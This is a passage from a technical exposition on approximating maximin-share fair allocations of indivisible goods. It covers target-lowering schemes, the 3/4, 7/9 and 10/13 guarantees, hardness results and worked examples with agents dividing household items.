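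The arbitrator can run this scheme on each agent's values and use the worst bundle's value as her target, the number that stands in for her share. The target is at most her share, since she can actually make that division, and at least 1 − ε times her share. The proof of the guarantee works for any target up to the share, so she gets at least

3/4 · (1 − ε)

of her share. Choosing ε small enough brings this as close to 3/4 as he likes.

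Running time rises steeply with precision. Alon, Azar and colleagues, in *Approximation Schemes for Scheduling on Parallel Machines*, describe a scheme that rounds the long jobs to a few standard lengths and packs the short ones into equal parcels. This limits the number of possible loads for each machine, regardless of the number of jobs. The running time grows linearly with the number of jobs, but the constant grows exponentially with 1/ε. For a precision of one tenth, their bound on the number of possible loads is 150⁶⁰⁰, which has more than 1,300 digits. They also note that no scheme can have a running time polynomial in both the number of jobs and 1/ε unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

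This obstacle does not arise when the number of agents is small and fixed. *Near-Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness for Few Agents* (2026) uses a scheme that finds near-maximin partitions in time that is also polynomial in 1/ε.

A greedy rule gives a much quicker estimate. It takes the goods from most to least valuable and adds each one to the bundle worth least so far. Alon and colleagues report that the worst bundle is then worth at least 3/4 of the maximin share. Using this estimate as the target would guarantee only 3/4 · 3/4 = 9/16 of a share, but the rule is useful for checking a finished allocation.

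### Starting too high and coming down

An agent's target must be low enough that the procedure is certain to give her a bundle, and any target up to her share is low enough. The target must also be at least her share, so that a bundle worth 3/4 of the target is worth at least 3/4 of the share. Only the share itself is sure to meet both conditions.

The arbitrator needs to be sure of only the second condition in advance, because he can see after the run whether every agent got a bundle. He therefore starts with each agent's proportional share, which is never below her maximin share. If the run succeeds, every agent has at least 3/4 of her maximin share, and he never needs to learn what the maximin shares are.

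Here is a case in which the first target is too high. Four agents all value three goods at 2 and five goods at 1. Their total is 11, so the first target is 2.75 and an agent needs 2.0625. Their true share is only 2, since four bundles cannot all reach 3. None of the removal rules applies:

| Bundle on offer | Value |
|---|---|
| {1} | 2 |
| {4, 5} | 2 |
| {7, 8, 9}, where good 9 is an added good worth 0 | 2 |
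| {1, 9} | 2 |

The starting bags are worth 3, 3, 3 and 2, and there are no loose goods. Three agents take the first three bags, and the fourth refuses the last one, although it is worth her full share.

The proof that an agent gets a bundle uses only her own values and the assumption that her target is at most her maximin share. If she gets nothing, her target must be above her share, so the arbitrator can lower the target and start again.

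Suppose he lowers an agent's target by 1% each time she fails. Once the target is at or below her share, she never fails again, so it never ends up more than 1% below the share. Everyone then gets at least 0.99 · 3/4 of her share. However, the number of runs depends on the size of the values. If two agents value three goods at 10³⁰, 1 and 1, the first target is 5 · 10²⁹ and the share is 2, so he needs more than 6,000 reductions for the agent who doesn't get the large good.

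### How Garg and Taki reach exactly 3/4

Garg and Taki avoid both the loss and the dependence on the size of the values. Their algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the numbers of agents and goods, however many digits the values have.

Removing the single good, the middle pair or the triple is safe at any target, so the algorithm makes these removals first and never undoes them. After each removal, it resets every remaining agent's target to her average, which is her value for the remaining goods divided by the number of agents left.

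The earlier tests show only that the uneven pair {1, 2n+1} is worth less than a full target to every agent who stays. If an agent's target is above her share, the pair may be worth more than her share, and removing it may harm her. All removals from the first uneven pair onwards are therefore tentative.

Once no rule applies, the algorithm forms the starting bags and looks for agents whose targets are provably too high. As before, a bag is heavy for an agent if its starting pair is worth more than her target, and light if the pair is worth less than 3/4 of it. An agent with no more heavy bags than light ones is safe, because each heavy bag is worth less than 9/8 of her target and each finished light bag less than 7/8, so these bags average at most her target.

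For an agent with more heavy bags than light ones, the algorithm adds up her light starting pairs and all the loose goods. If her target is at most her share, this total is at least 7/8 of her target for each light bag. An agent who fails this check must have a target above her share. The algorithm takes the first such agent in a fixed order, undoes the tentative removals, and lowers her target to the largest of five numbers:

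| Candidate for the new target | What changes if the target falls this far |
|---|---|
| 4/3 of her value for good 1 | She accepts the single good |
| 4/3 of her value for the middle pair | She accepts the middle pair |
| 4/3 of her value for the triple | She accepts the triple |
| 4/3 of her value for a pair made of the best high-ranked good and the best loose good left after the tentative removals | She accepts an uneven pair |
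| Her light pairs and loose goods together, divided by 7/8 of the number of light bags | She passes the check |

The new target cannot be below her share. At any target between the old and the new one, she would refuse the same bundles and fail the same check, so her share cannot lie in that range.

In the example with four agents, each agent has three heavy bags and one light bag. The light bag holds two goods worth 2 in total, and there are no loose goods, but 7/8 of the target is about 2.41. The first four candidates are all 4/3 · 2 = 8/3, and the fifth is 2 ÷ (7/8) = 16/7, so agent 1's target becomes 8/3. She now needs only 2 and leaves with a good worth 2. The other three agents each have an average of 9/3 = 3 and need 2.25. One of them leaves with three goods worth 1 each, and the last two each get a good worth 2 and a good worth 1.

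An agent whose target falls to one of the first three numbers leaves in a final removal, so there are at most n updates of the first three kinds. The same agent can have another update of the fourth kind only after one of these, and another of the fifth kind only after an update of one of the other four kinds. This allows O(n³) updates in total. Including the sorting and the conversion back to real goods, the algorithm takes O(nm(n⁴ + log m)) time.

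### Huang and Zhou's search

Huang and Zhou's method of lowering the targets depends less on the details of the procedure. The first version of their paper, from late 2025, came arbitrarily close to 7/9. The 2026 version reaches exactly 7/9 in strongly polynomial time, using a search that the language model GPT-6.1 Pro proposed and Huang and Zhou verified.

The search treats the allocation procedure almost as a black box. It relies on one property: an agent whose target is at most her share always gets a bundle worth 7/9 of that target, whatever the other agents' targets are. The search starts from the proportional shares and records every bundle that each agent refuses. If an agent ends a run with nothing, her new target is

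b = 9/7 · (her value for the best bundle she refused),

so that she would now just accept that bundle. All agents who got nothing have their targets lowered at once, and the procedure starts again on the full set of goods.

The new target b is lower than the old one, because she refused the bundle. It is also never below her share. If it were, we could run the procedure again with her target equal to her true share and the other targets as they were in the failed run. Her best refused bundle would still be worth less than 7/9 of her target, so she would refuse everything she refused before. She would also accept everything she accepted before, since her target has fallen. The procedure uses the targets only in these comparisons and breaks ties by fixed rules, so it would make the same choices and again leave her with nothing. This contradicts the fact that an agent whose target equals her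 share always gets a bundle.

In the example with four agents, an agent now needs 7/9 · 2.75, or about 2.14. The first three agents take a 2 and a 1 each. Agent 4 refuses the last two goods, worth 2 together, so her target falls to 18/7 and the amount she needs falls to 2. In the second run she accepts two goods worth 1 each, and the others again get 3 each.

The remaining worry is the number of runs, since each new target might be only slightly lower than the last. Huang and Zhou bound it by counting the bundles that an agent can refuse:

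- Before the procedure first starts to fill a bag good by good, every bundle it tests has at most four goods, and at least one of them ranks among the first 4n. Across all agents, these bundles give at most O(n³m²) possible targets.
- From then on, the procedure adds goods in order of rank, so a few positions in the ranking determine the contents of a bag. As long as the same agents and goods reach this stage, at most O(n²m²) further runs can fail.
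- The agents and goods that reach this stage can change at most O(n³m²) times.

Multiplying the last two bounds gives O(n⁵m⁴) runs. Each takes O(n²m) time, so the search takes O(n⁷m⁵) time in total.

| | Garg and Taki | Huang and Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | 3/4 | 7/9 |
| Starting target | Proportional share | Proportional share |
| Lowered target in the example | 8/3 | 18/7 |
| Time | O(nm(n⁴ + log m)) | O(n⁷m⁵) |
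| Ten agents and 100 goods, ignoring constants | About 10⁷ steps | About 10¹⁷ steps |

The figures in the last row are upper limits, not measured running times. Both algorithms stop as soon as every agent has a bundle, which may happen in the first run.

### A complete run

Four agents, A, B, C and D, have these sorted values for thirteen goods:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
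|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 12 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every row adds up to 48, so everyone's first target is 12 and everyone needs at least 9. All four would accept good 1, and the arbitrator gives it to D.

Three agents remain, with goods worth 36 to each of them, so the target is still 12. The goods move up one place, and position 2 becomes good 1. With n = 3, the rules offer these bundles:

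| Bundle | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single good {1} | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Middle pair {3, 4} | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Triple {5, 6, 7} | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Uneven pair {1, 7} | 8 | 8 | 7 |

Nobody reaches 9, so the arbitrator starts three bags from the first six goods:

| Bag | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 6} | 9 | 8 | 8 | A takes it |
| {2, 5} | 8 | 9 | 8 | B takes it |
| {3, 4} | | | 8 | C refuses it |
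| {3, 4, 7} | | | 10 | C takes it |

No starting pair is worth more than 12 to anyone and nobody left with an uneven pair, so Garg and Taki's check lowers no one's target. The target of 12 is everyone's true share, though the arbitrator did not need to know this. For example, A can make bundles worth 12 each from 12, 6 + 4 + 2, 5 + 4 + 3 and 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1.

These are the agents' values for the real goods:

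| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottage | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Boat | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Violin | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Painting | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Carpet | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Desk | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Clock | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Camera | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Mirror | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Lamp | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Vase | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bicycle | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Radio | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

To convert the allocation, the arbitrator goes back to the original positions by adding 1 to every number used after D left. A holds positions 2 and 7, B holds 3 and 6, and C holds 4, 5 and 8. The agents pick in that order, and the arbitrator lets them break ties as they like:

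| Turn | Agent | Her pick | Its value to her | Her value for the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | Cottage | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | A | Boat | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | B | Violin | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | C | Painting | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | C | Clock | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | B | Desk | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | A | Carpet | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | C | Camera | 3 | 2 |

A and B now have 10 each, C has 13 and D has 12. Five goods are left over. If the mirror goes to A and the lamp to B, both reach 12, and all four agents have their full shares.

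### Where a run by hand goes wrong

Letting an agent leave with any bundle that satisfies her is unsafe. If she takes two large goods, for example, another agent may be left with far less than her own share.

Both n and the ranks of the goods change after a removal, so the arbitrator has to update both. Suppose one of three agents values five goods at 6, 5, 5, 1 and 1, so her share is 6. Another agent leaves with good 1. Now n = 2, and the middle pair is the second and third of the remaining goods, which she values at 5 + 1. If the arbitrator updates n but keeps the old labels, he offers goods 2 and 3, which she values at 5 + 5. If the third agent takes them, the goods left for her are worth only 2.

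**Skipped rules.** Skipping a rule can make the uneven pair unsafe, and it can also leave an agent with too little when the bags are filled. Suppose seven agents each value twenty large goods at 16 apiece and thirty small goods at 1 apiece. Each agent's share is 50, so each needs 37.5. If the arbitrator forgets the triple, the other three rules offer at most 32, so he starts seven bags with two large goods each. Adding five small goods to a bag brings it to 37, which nobody accepts, and then adding a large good brings it to 53. Six such bags use up all the loose goods, and the last agent is left with 32. If he had tested the triple, six agents would have left with three large goods each, and the seventh would have had goods worth 62.

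### Checking a finished allocation

The check uses only the agents' original values for the real goods. The arbitrator can show that an agent has too little by finding a division of the goods into n bundles, each worth more to her than 4/3 of what she received. To show that she has enough, the arbitrator needs an upper bound on her maximin share.

The simplest upper bound on an agent's maximin share is her proportional share. If every agent's bundle is worth at least 3/4 of her proportional share, the allocation therefore meets the 3/4 guarantee. An allocation can fail this test and still meet the guarantee. The earlier agent with values 10, 1 and 1 receives her full maximin share if she gets the two small goods, but they are worth only 2 to her, and 3/4 of her proportional share is 4.5.

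Setting aside her most valuable goods often gives a better limit. Removing one agent with any single good never lowers another agent's share, so for every k below n, an agent's share is at most

(her value for all but her k best goods) / (n − k).

For the agent who values the goods at 10, 1 and 1, setting aside the good worth 10 gives a limit of 2/1 = 2, which equals her share. If all values are whole numbers, the arbitrator can also round any limit down. In the example with four agents, rounding lowers the limit from 2.75 to 2, which is the true share.

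The greedy rule gives another quick test. Its worst bundle is worth at least 3/4 of an agent's share, so an agent who values her own bundle at least as much as that one has received at least 3/4 of her share, even if the arbitrator doesn't know what her share is.

A computer can find the shares exactly in small cases. Thirteen goods, for example, can be put into four labelled bundles in 4¹³, or about 67 million, ways, most of which differ only in the labels. For larger cases, integer programming, a standard method for optimising over whole-number choices, often works in practice. Kurokawa and colleagues describe how the fair-division website Spliddit originally used it to look first for an envy-free allocation, then for a proportional one, and then for one with the highest possible fraction of the maximin share.

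*The Existence of Maximin Share Allocations is Δ₂ᵖ-complete* (Gupta and Seetharaman, 2026) proves that checking whether a given allocation gives every agent her full share is co-NP-complete, so no polynomial-time test works in every case unless P = NP. Roughly, a short proof that an allocation fails is a division of the goods in which some agent values every bundle more than the one she received, but there may be no short proof that an allocation succeeds.

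The proof encodes a partition problem in one agent's share. Suppose she is one of three agents and values five goods at 5, 1, 6, 4 and 2. Her share is 6, because she can make the bundles 5 + 1, 6 and 4 + 2, so she falls short if she receives only the good worth 5. If the values are 7, 1, 10, 4 and 2, no division gives three bundles worth 8 each, so her share is 7 and the good worth 7 is enough. The last three values are double 3, 2 and 1 in the first case, which split into two groups with equal sums, and double 5, 2 and 1 in the second, which do not.

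### Deciding whether everyone can have the full share

Every instance has a 3/4-MMS allocation, but an arbitrator may want to know whether a particular instance also has one that gives every agent their full maximin share. Bouveret and Lemaître asked more than a decade ago how hard this is to decide. In September 2026, Gupta and Seetharaman proved that the problem is Δ₂ᵖ-complete, even with only five agents.

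The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. One example is whether an agent can divide the goods into n bundles worth at least q each, since the division itself is the evidence. Δ₂ᵖ contains the questions that a polynomial-time procedure can settle with the help of an oracle, an imaginary device that immediately answers any NP question. Each question to the oracle may depend on the earlier answers.

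Deciding whether a full-share allocation exists fits this description. If four agents each value the goods at 1,000 in total, and every good has a whole-number value, then each share is a whole number from 0 to 250. Each answer halves the range, so eight questions are enough to find one agent's share. After finding all the shares, the procedure uses one last question to check whether some allocation gives every agent at least her share. Zbigniew Lonc and Mirosław Truszczyński had already shown in 2020 that the problem belongs to Δ₂ᵖ.

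"Complete" means that the problem is also as hard as any in the class. Gupta and Seetharaman prove this by translating a known Δ₂ᵖ-complete problem into an allocation problem. The known problem is to decide, for a logical formula with its variables in a fixed order, whether the last variable is true in the satisfying assignment that comes first in dictionary order, with "true" ranked before "false". A fast method for deciding whether a full-share allocation exists would give fast methods for every problem in Δ₂ᵖ, which includes all of NP.

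A simpler construction gives a weaker result for three agents. It starts from nine goods that are worth 120 in total to each agent. Each agent's maximin share is 40, but no allocation gives all three agents 40. For each number w in a list with sum 3T, the construction adds a good that every agent values at 121w.

If the list splits into three groups that each sum to T, everyone's share is 121T + 40. An allocation that doesn't split the added goods evenly leaves someone with at most 121(T − 1) + 120 = 121T − 1, even if she gets all nine original goods. An allocation that splits them evenly also fails, because the nine original goods cannot satisfy everyone. So no full-share allocation exists. If the list doesn't split evenly, Gupta and Seetharaman show that a full-share allocation exists. Deciding whether one exists is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the list splits evenly.

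They also show that, unless P = NP, no method running in time polynomial in both the instance size and 1/ε can come within a factor of 1 − ε of the best fraction that a particular instance allows.

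## Where the 3/4 proof stops, and the first guarantees above it

The gains over 3/4 obtained by Garg and Taki and by Akrami and colleagues shrink towards zero as the number of agents grows. A better analysis of the same procedure cannot prevent this, because for every number of agents n there is an instance where bags that start with goods k and 2n + 1 − k cannot guarantee much more than 3/4.

### An instance that defeats the pairs

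In this instance, n agents have identical values for 3n − 1 goods. There are two goods worth 2n − 1, two worth 2n − 2, and so on down to two worth n, followed by another n − 1 goods worth n. As a formula,

v(j) = 2n − 1 − ⌊(j − 1)/2⌋ for j ≤ 2n, and v(j) = n for j > 2n,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With four agents, the values are:

| Good | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
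| Value | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each of the four agents has a maximin share of 14, because the goods split into 7 + 7, 6 + 4 + 4, 6 + 4 + 4 and 5 + 5 + 4. The procedure starts its bags with 7 + 4, 7 + 4, 6 + 5 and 6 + 5, all worth 11. For a 3/4 guarantee, each agent needs 10.5, so all four take a bag at once. This leaves three goods worth 4 each. If three of the agents get one each, the fourth still has only 11, about 0.786 of her share.

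Raising the promised value helps only up to a point. The four removal rules offer bundles worth 7, 11, 12 and 11. If every agent needs more than 12, none of the rules applies, and each of the four bags needs a loose good. There are only three loose goods, so three agents receive bags worth 15 and the last bag stays at 11.

Each of the three finished bags is worth one unit more than a full share, and the last bag falls short by those three units. With n agents, the share is 4n − 2, the n − 1 finished bags are worth 4n − 1 each, and the last bag is worth 3n − 1. As n grows, one unit becomes negligible compared with a share, but the number of bags that waste a unit grows about as fast as the share does, so the last agent's loss approaches a quarter of her share.

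The best bundle on offer from the removal rules is the triple, worth 3n. The procedure therefore fails whenever it promises more than

3n / (4n − 2) = 3/4 + 3/(8n − 4).

| Agents | Share | Starting bag | Starting bag as a fraction of the share | Limit on the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 11 | 0.7857 | 0.8571 |
| 20 | 78 | 59 | 0.7564 | 0.7692 |
| 100 | 398 | 299 | 0.7513 | 0.7538 |
| 1,000 | 3,998 | 2,999 | 0.7501 | 0.7504 |

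Akrami and colleagues used the instance against the paired bags in 2023, but it is older. Akrami and Garg also credit Deuermeyer, Friesen and Langston (1982) and Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2021), who had used it to show the limits of greedy algorithms for approximating a maximin share. The greedy rule that adds each good to the currently least valuable bundle fails in the same way. With four agents, it produces bundles worth 15, 15, 15 and 11.

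This limits only the method, because agents with identical valuations can always have their full shares. The partition above puts the two most valuable goods in one bundle, which the paired bags never do.

### Letting the shares fall a little

Akrami and Garg were the first to prove a guarantee that exceeds 3/4 by the same fixed amount for any number of agents. Two steps of the earlier proof fail when the guarantee is raised to 3/4 + ε.

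The first is the removal of the uneven pair {1, 2n+1}, which can now lower the remaining agents' shares. The earlier proofs compensated by adding dummy goods, but this worked only for an ε that shrinks like 1/n. Akrami and Garg add no dummy goods and instead prove that no share falls below 1 − 4ε, however many uneven pairs are removed.

They keep the single good, the triple and the uneven pair, drop the middle pair, and add a rule for the four goods {3n−2, 3n−1, 3n, 3n+1}. The new rule follows the same pattern as the single good, the middle pair and the triple, so it is safe at any promise. When the rule no longer applies, every good after the first 3n is worth less than a quarter of the promise.

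**Why the losses don't add up.** Take an agent who stays, and her MMS partition from before the uneven pairs left. Each pair contained a large good, worth less than 3/4 + ε to her, and a small one, worth less than 1/4 + ε/3. If a bundle lost one of each, she can discard it, since one agent has left as well. She merges the other damaged bundles in separate groups. In one of the worst groups, one bundle has lost three small goods and three bundles have lost a large good each. Three agents left with these goods, so the four damaged bundles only have to yield one new bundle. What remains of them is worth at least

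(1 − 3(1/4 + ε/3)) + 3(1 − (3/4 + ε)) = 1 − 4ε.

A bundle that has lost four or more small goods is merged with at least four bundles that have each lost a large good. Each of those four or more bundles keeps a value of more than 1/4 − ε, so together they are again worth more than 1 − 4ε. Each damaged bundle belongs to at most one group, so the value of a new bundle is reduced only by the losses in its own group.

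**How the arbitrator repays the loss.** He rescales the remaining agents' values so that their reduced shares are 1 again, and promises them a slightly larger fraction, 3/4 + δ, with

δ = 4ε / (1 − 4ε).

Then (1 − 4ε)(3/4 + δ) = 3/4 + ε, so an agent who gets 3/4 + δ of her reduced share gets 3/4 + ε of her original share. The bag-filling stage now has to guarantee 3/4 + δ of the reduced share.

### Two ways to fill the bags

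The second step that fails is the bound of 1/4 on loose goods, so a finished bag may now be worth up to 1 + 4δ/3 to a waiting agent. If there are many bags and each exceeds 1 by that much, the proof fails, as the limiting instance shows.

Only some agents are at risk, and Akrami and Garg call them problematic. An agent is problematic if she values no starting pair above one share but values good 2n + 1 at 1/4 − 5δ or more. They use δ = 3/956, so the threshold is about 0.234. All agents in the limiting instance are problematic, since they value each loose good at slightly more than 1/4. The procedure depends on whether more than 59/60 of the agents are problematic.

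**At most 59/60 of the agents are problematic.** The arbitrator uses the old paired bags, but if several agents accept a bag, a problematic agent among them gets it. Suppose a problematic agent is left without a bag at the end. She values every bag that went to a non-problematic agent at less than 3/4 + δ, because otherwise a problematic agent would have received it. Each of these bags falls short of a full share by more than 1/4 − δ = 236/956, while each bag that went to a problematic agent exceeds a full share by less than 4δ/3 = 4/956. The shortfall on one bag of the first kind therefore offsets the excess on 59 of the second, so the goods cannot run out.

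Agents who are not problematic need no priority. If such an agent values no starting pair above one share, her loose goods are worth less than 1/4 − 5δ, so every finished bag is worth less than one share. For agents with heavy bags, the 3/4 proof's comparison of heavy and light bags has enough slack for any δ up to 0.011.

**More than 59/60 are problematic.** The arbitrator first hands out every starting pair that somebody accepts, then applies a new rule that gives the two most valuable goods, {1, 2}, to anyone who values them at 3/4 + δ or more.

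A problematic agent who has refused every starting pair keeps an MMS value of at least 1 − 12δ, no matter how many agents leave with the two best goods. She values {1, 2n} at less than 3/4 + δ and good 2n at 1/4 − 5δ or more, so good 1 is worth less than 1/2 + 6δ to her. If two bundles of her MMS partition each lose one of the two goods, she can merge what is left of them into a bundle worth at least 1 − 12δ.

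In the limiting instance with 1,000 agents, 494 leave under this rule. The first gets goods worth 3,998, exactly a full share, and later ones get less. The remaining goods are worth about 4,479 per agent for the other 506, well above a full share.

When nobody accepts the two best goods any more, the arbitrator applies the triple and the four-good rule again. He then starts each bag with three goods,

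{k, 2n + 1 − k, 2n + k},

where n is the current number of agents. Every loose good now ranks below the first 3n and is worth less than 3/16 + δ/4, so a bag that needed one finishes below 15/16 + 5δ/4. That is less than the reduced share of 1 − 12δ.

The remaining danger is a starting bag worth more than 1 − 12δ. Let bag t be the last such bag for a problematic agent. She refused the two best goods, so the third good in bag t must be worth more than 1/4 − 13δ, and a similar argument shows that its second good is worth more than 3/8 − 77δ/6. Every bag from 1 to t is then worth more than

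7/8 − 233δ/6

to her, and the proof needs this to be at least 3/4 + δ, so that she would accept any of them. The largest δ that satisfies this is 3/956, which corresponds to ε = 3/3836. The later bags start just below the promise, and a count of the small goods in her partition shows that there are enough to complete them.

Non-problematic agents have priority throughout this second procedure. They value each bag that goes to a problematic agent at less than 3/4 + δ, and each other bag at less than twice that. Fewer than one bag in 60 goes to a non-problematic agent, so the total value of the bags to any such agent stays well below n, and none of them can be left without a bag.

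### Moving the last good down the ranking

Heidari and colleagues observe that Akrami and Garg's analysis is tight for Akrami and Garg's algorithm, so a larger guarantee required a different algorithm. The new algorithm by Heidari and colleagues guarantees 10/13. It keeps the outline of removals, two cases and bag filling, but changes each part.

The earlier rules fix the ranks of all the goods on offer. Heidari and colleagues fix all but the last, and move the last good as far down the ranking as possible while somebody still accepts the bundle. Here is one of their examples, with two agents whose shares are 13 and who need 10:

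| Good | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

| Rule | Old bundle | New bundle | Who accepts the new bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle pair | {2, 3} | {2, 5} | Agent 1 |
| Triple | {3, 4, 5} | {3, 4, 6} | Agent 2 |
| Uneven pair | {1, 5} | {1, 6} | Agent 2 |

The change saves a better good for later, and it also lets us infer something about any agent harmed when an uneven pair is removed. Suppose removing the pair {1, x} lowers her maximin share below 1. Then she values the pair at more than 1, since otherwise removing it would have been safe. Nobody accepted {1, x+1}, so she values that pair at less than 10/13. Good x is therefore worth at least 3/13 more to her than good x+1.

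The other rules make this more precise. Good 1 is worth less than 10/13 and good x less than 10/39, so good x must be worth more than 3/13 and good x + 1 less than 1/39. A harmed agent thus has no good worth between 1/39 and 3/13 (roughly 0.026 and 0.231). When the arbitrator adds small goods to a bag, its value barely overshoots the promise, so the procedure recovers part of the value she lost in the removal.

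### Deciding later who gets a removed bundle

After the first round of removals, when n′ agents remain, Heidari and colleagues colour all the original agents. An agent is green if she values good 2n′ + 1 at 3/13 or more, and red otherwise. The proof needs one colour to have priority, even among the agents already removed. But the colours depend on which goods remain, so they can't be known until the removals are over.

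The solution is to choose the bundles first and their owners later. At each step, the arbitrator chooses a bundle only if it and the bundles already chosen can all go to different agents who accept them. Once he knows the colours, he assigns the bundles so that as many agents of the preferred colour as possible get one.

In another of their examples, five agents share seventeen goods, and the arbitrator sets aside three bundles. An agent accepts a bundle worth at least 10/13, or about 0.769:

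| | {9, 10, 13} | {4, 5} | {1, 16} | Good 8 | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.769 | 0.846 | 0.769 | 0.308 | Green |
| Agent 2 | 0.647 | 0.941 | 0.706 | 0.235 | Green |
| Agent 3 | 0.632 | 0.947 | 0.684 | 0.211 | Red |
| Agent 4 | 0.667 | 1.048 | 0.667 | 0.238 | Green |
| Agent 5 | 0.692 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.231 | Green |

Only agent 1 accepts the first bundle, so agent 5 has to take the third. Agents 2, 3 and 4 could each take {4, 5}. Two agents will remain, and good 8 is the fifth-best remaining good, so it determines the colours. Red has priority here, and agent 3 gets the bundle.

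Red has priority if at least n/√2 of the original n agents, about 71%, are green. Otherwise green has priority. Simple counts then protect whichever colour has priority. For a promise of α and a green fraction of x, they require

α(2 − x) ≤ 1 and (4α − 2)x + α(1 − x) ≤ 1.

The first condition protects a waiting red agent, who values each bundle given to a green agent at less than α and each bundle given to a red agent at no more than 2α. The second condition protects a waiting green agent, who values each bundle given to a red agent at less than α and each bundle given to a green agent at no more than 4α − 2. Increasing x makes the first condition easier to satisfy and the second harder. Both conditions allow the same α, about 0.7735, when x = 1/√2. This is slightly more than 10/13.

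### The bags and the quantities that stay bounded

If there are few green agents, the arbitrator starts bag k with goods k and n′ + k. Every agent then values each starting bag at least as much as the next, so the starting bags an agent would accept come first. A red agent values each loose good at less than 3/13, so the agent values any bag that needed loose goods at less than 10/13 + 3/13 = 1. The proof must still handle valuable starting bags, which are easier to count because all agents share this order.

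If green agents are numerous, the arbitrator first makes more removals. He uses the middle pair, the triple and the four-good rule again, together with a similar five-good rule and a pair {1, x} in which x can be any other good. With n″ agents left, he starts bag k with

{k, n″ + k, 3n″ + 1 − k}

and fills the bags from the last to the first.

Both kinds of pair removal can lower shares. The proof tracks these reductions with what Heidari and colleagues call calibration functions, which lower an agent's value for each good by an amount that depends only on that value. The allocation itself does not use these functions.

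The simplest function leaves values below 1/2 − λ unchanged. It lowers larger values by 2λ, but never below 1/2 − λ. Suppose λ is 0.02 and two goods are worth 0.52 and 0.50 to an agent whose share is 1. Together they are worth 1.02, so removing them may harm her. The function lowers both to 0.48, for a total of 0.96.

Her share under the lowered values is still at least 0.96. A bundle worth 1 loses at most 0.04 if it has at most one good worth 0.48 or more, and a bundle with two such goods keeps at least 0.48 from each. The two goods together are therefore worth no more than her share under these values, so any such pair can be removed safely. Lowering the values reduces her share by at most 0.04 once, and further removals of this kind do not reduce it again.

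For the uneven pairs in the first round, a more elaborate function keeps the reduced share at 12/13 or more. Akrami and Garg's bound of 1 − 4ε gives the same number, with ε = 1/52 because 10/13 = 3/4 + 1/52. But their proof keeps only the size of the reduced share, while we can also see from the calibrated values which goods lost value and by how much.

For most green agents, the proof then maintains two bounds under suitably lowered values:

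- Every bag except the first is worth at most one lowered share to an agent who is still waiting.
- The first bag and a bag that she refuses are together worth at most two lowered shares.

If she were left without a bag, these bounds would make all the goods together worth less than n″ lowered shares, which is impossible. The gap in a harmed agent's values helps prove the first bound. When the four-good rule fails, she values good 3n″ + 1 at less than 5/26. Since 5/26 lies inside the gap, she must value the good at less than 1/39. A bag that needs such a good therefore ends up worth less than 31/39, which is below 12/13 = 36/39. When the second round of removals lowers her share again, the proof uses another calibration function and checks more combinations of bags.

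### What the larger guarantees cost and gain

The arbitrator can find the bundles and their owners in polynomial time with standard matching methods. To favour a colour, he gives each link between a bundle and an agent of that colour weight n + 1 and every other link weight n, then finds the matching with the greatest total weight. The difficult part is again computing the maximin shares. In polynomial time, Heidari and colleagues can use Woeginger's approximation scheme to get as close to 10/13 as desired, but their procedure doesn't reach it exactly.

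| Guarantee | Decimal | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0.75000 | Removals that lower no share, and bags that start with a large and a smaller good |
| 3/4 + 3/3836 | 0.75078 | A bounded loss of share, the removal of the two best goods, and bags that start with three goods |
| 10/13 | 0.76923 | A movable last good, which leaves a gap in harmed agents' values, and calibration functions that exploit it |

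The second improvement is nearly 24 times as large as the first. Akrami and Garg's gain is tiny because their proof counts the same loss several times. Their δ is already about four times ε, and removing the two best goods then causes a loss of up to 12δ.

The constant 3/4 + 3/3836 improves on the earlier guarantee of 3/4 + min(1/36, 3/(16n − 4)) only when there are more than 240 agents, and 10/13 improves on it only when there are more than ten. Heidari and colleagues state that no α above 10/13 satisfies all the conditions in their proof.

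## Instances in which no allocation gives everyone the full share

No procedure can raise the guarantee to 1, because in some instances every allocation leaves somebody below her maximin share. Such instances are hard to find. Kurokawa and colleagues report that several groups, including their own, searched by computer without success. The instances they eventually built by hand depend on very precise values.

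### Few even splits, and small changes that make them clash

Their instance for three agents has twelve goods. It starts from a grid of numbers that is the same for everyone. Each number also carries two letters:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 17 (A, x) | 25 (A, y) | 12 (B, x) | 1 (C, z) |
| Row 2 | 2 (A, y) | 22 (B, z) | 3 (C, x) | 28 (C, y) |
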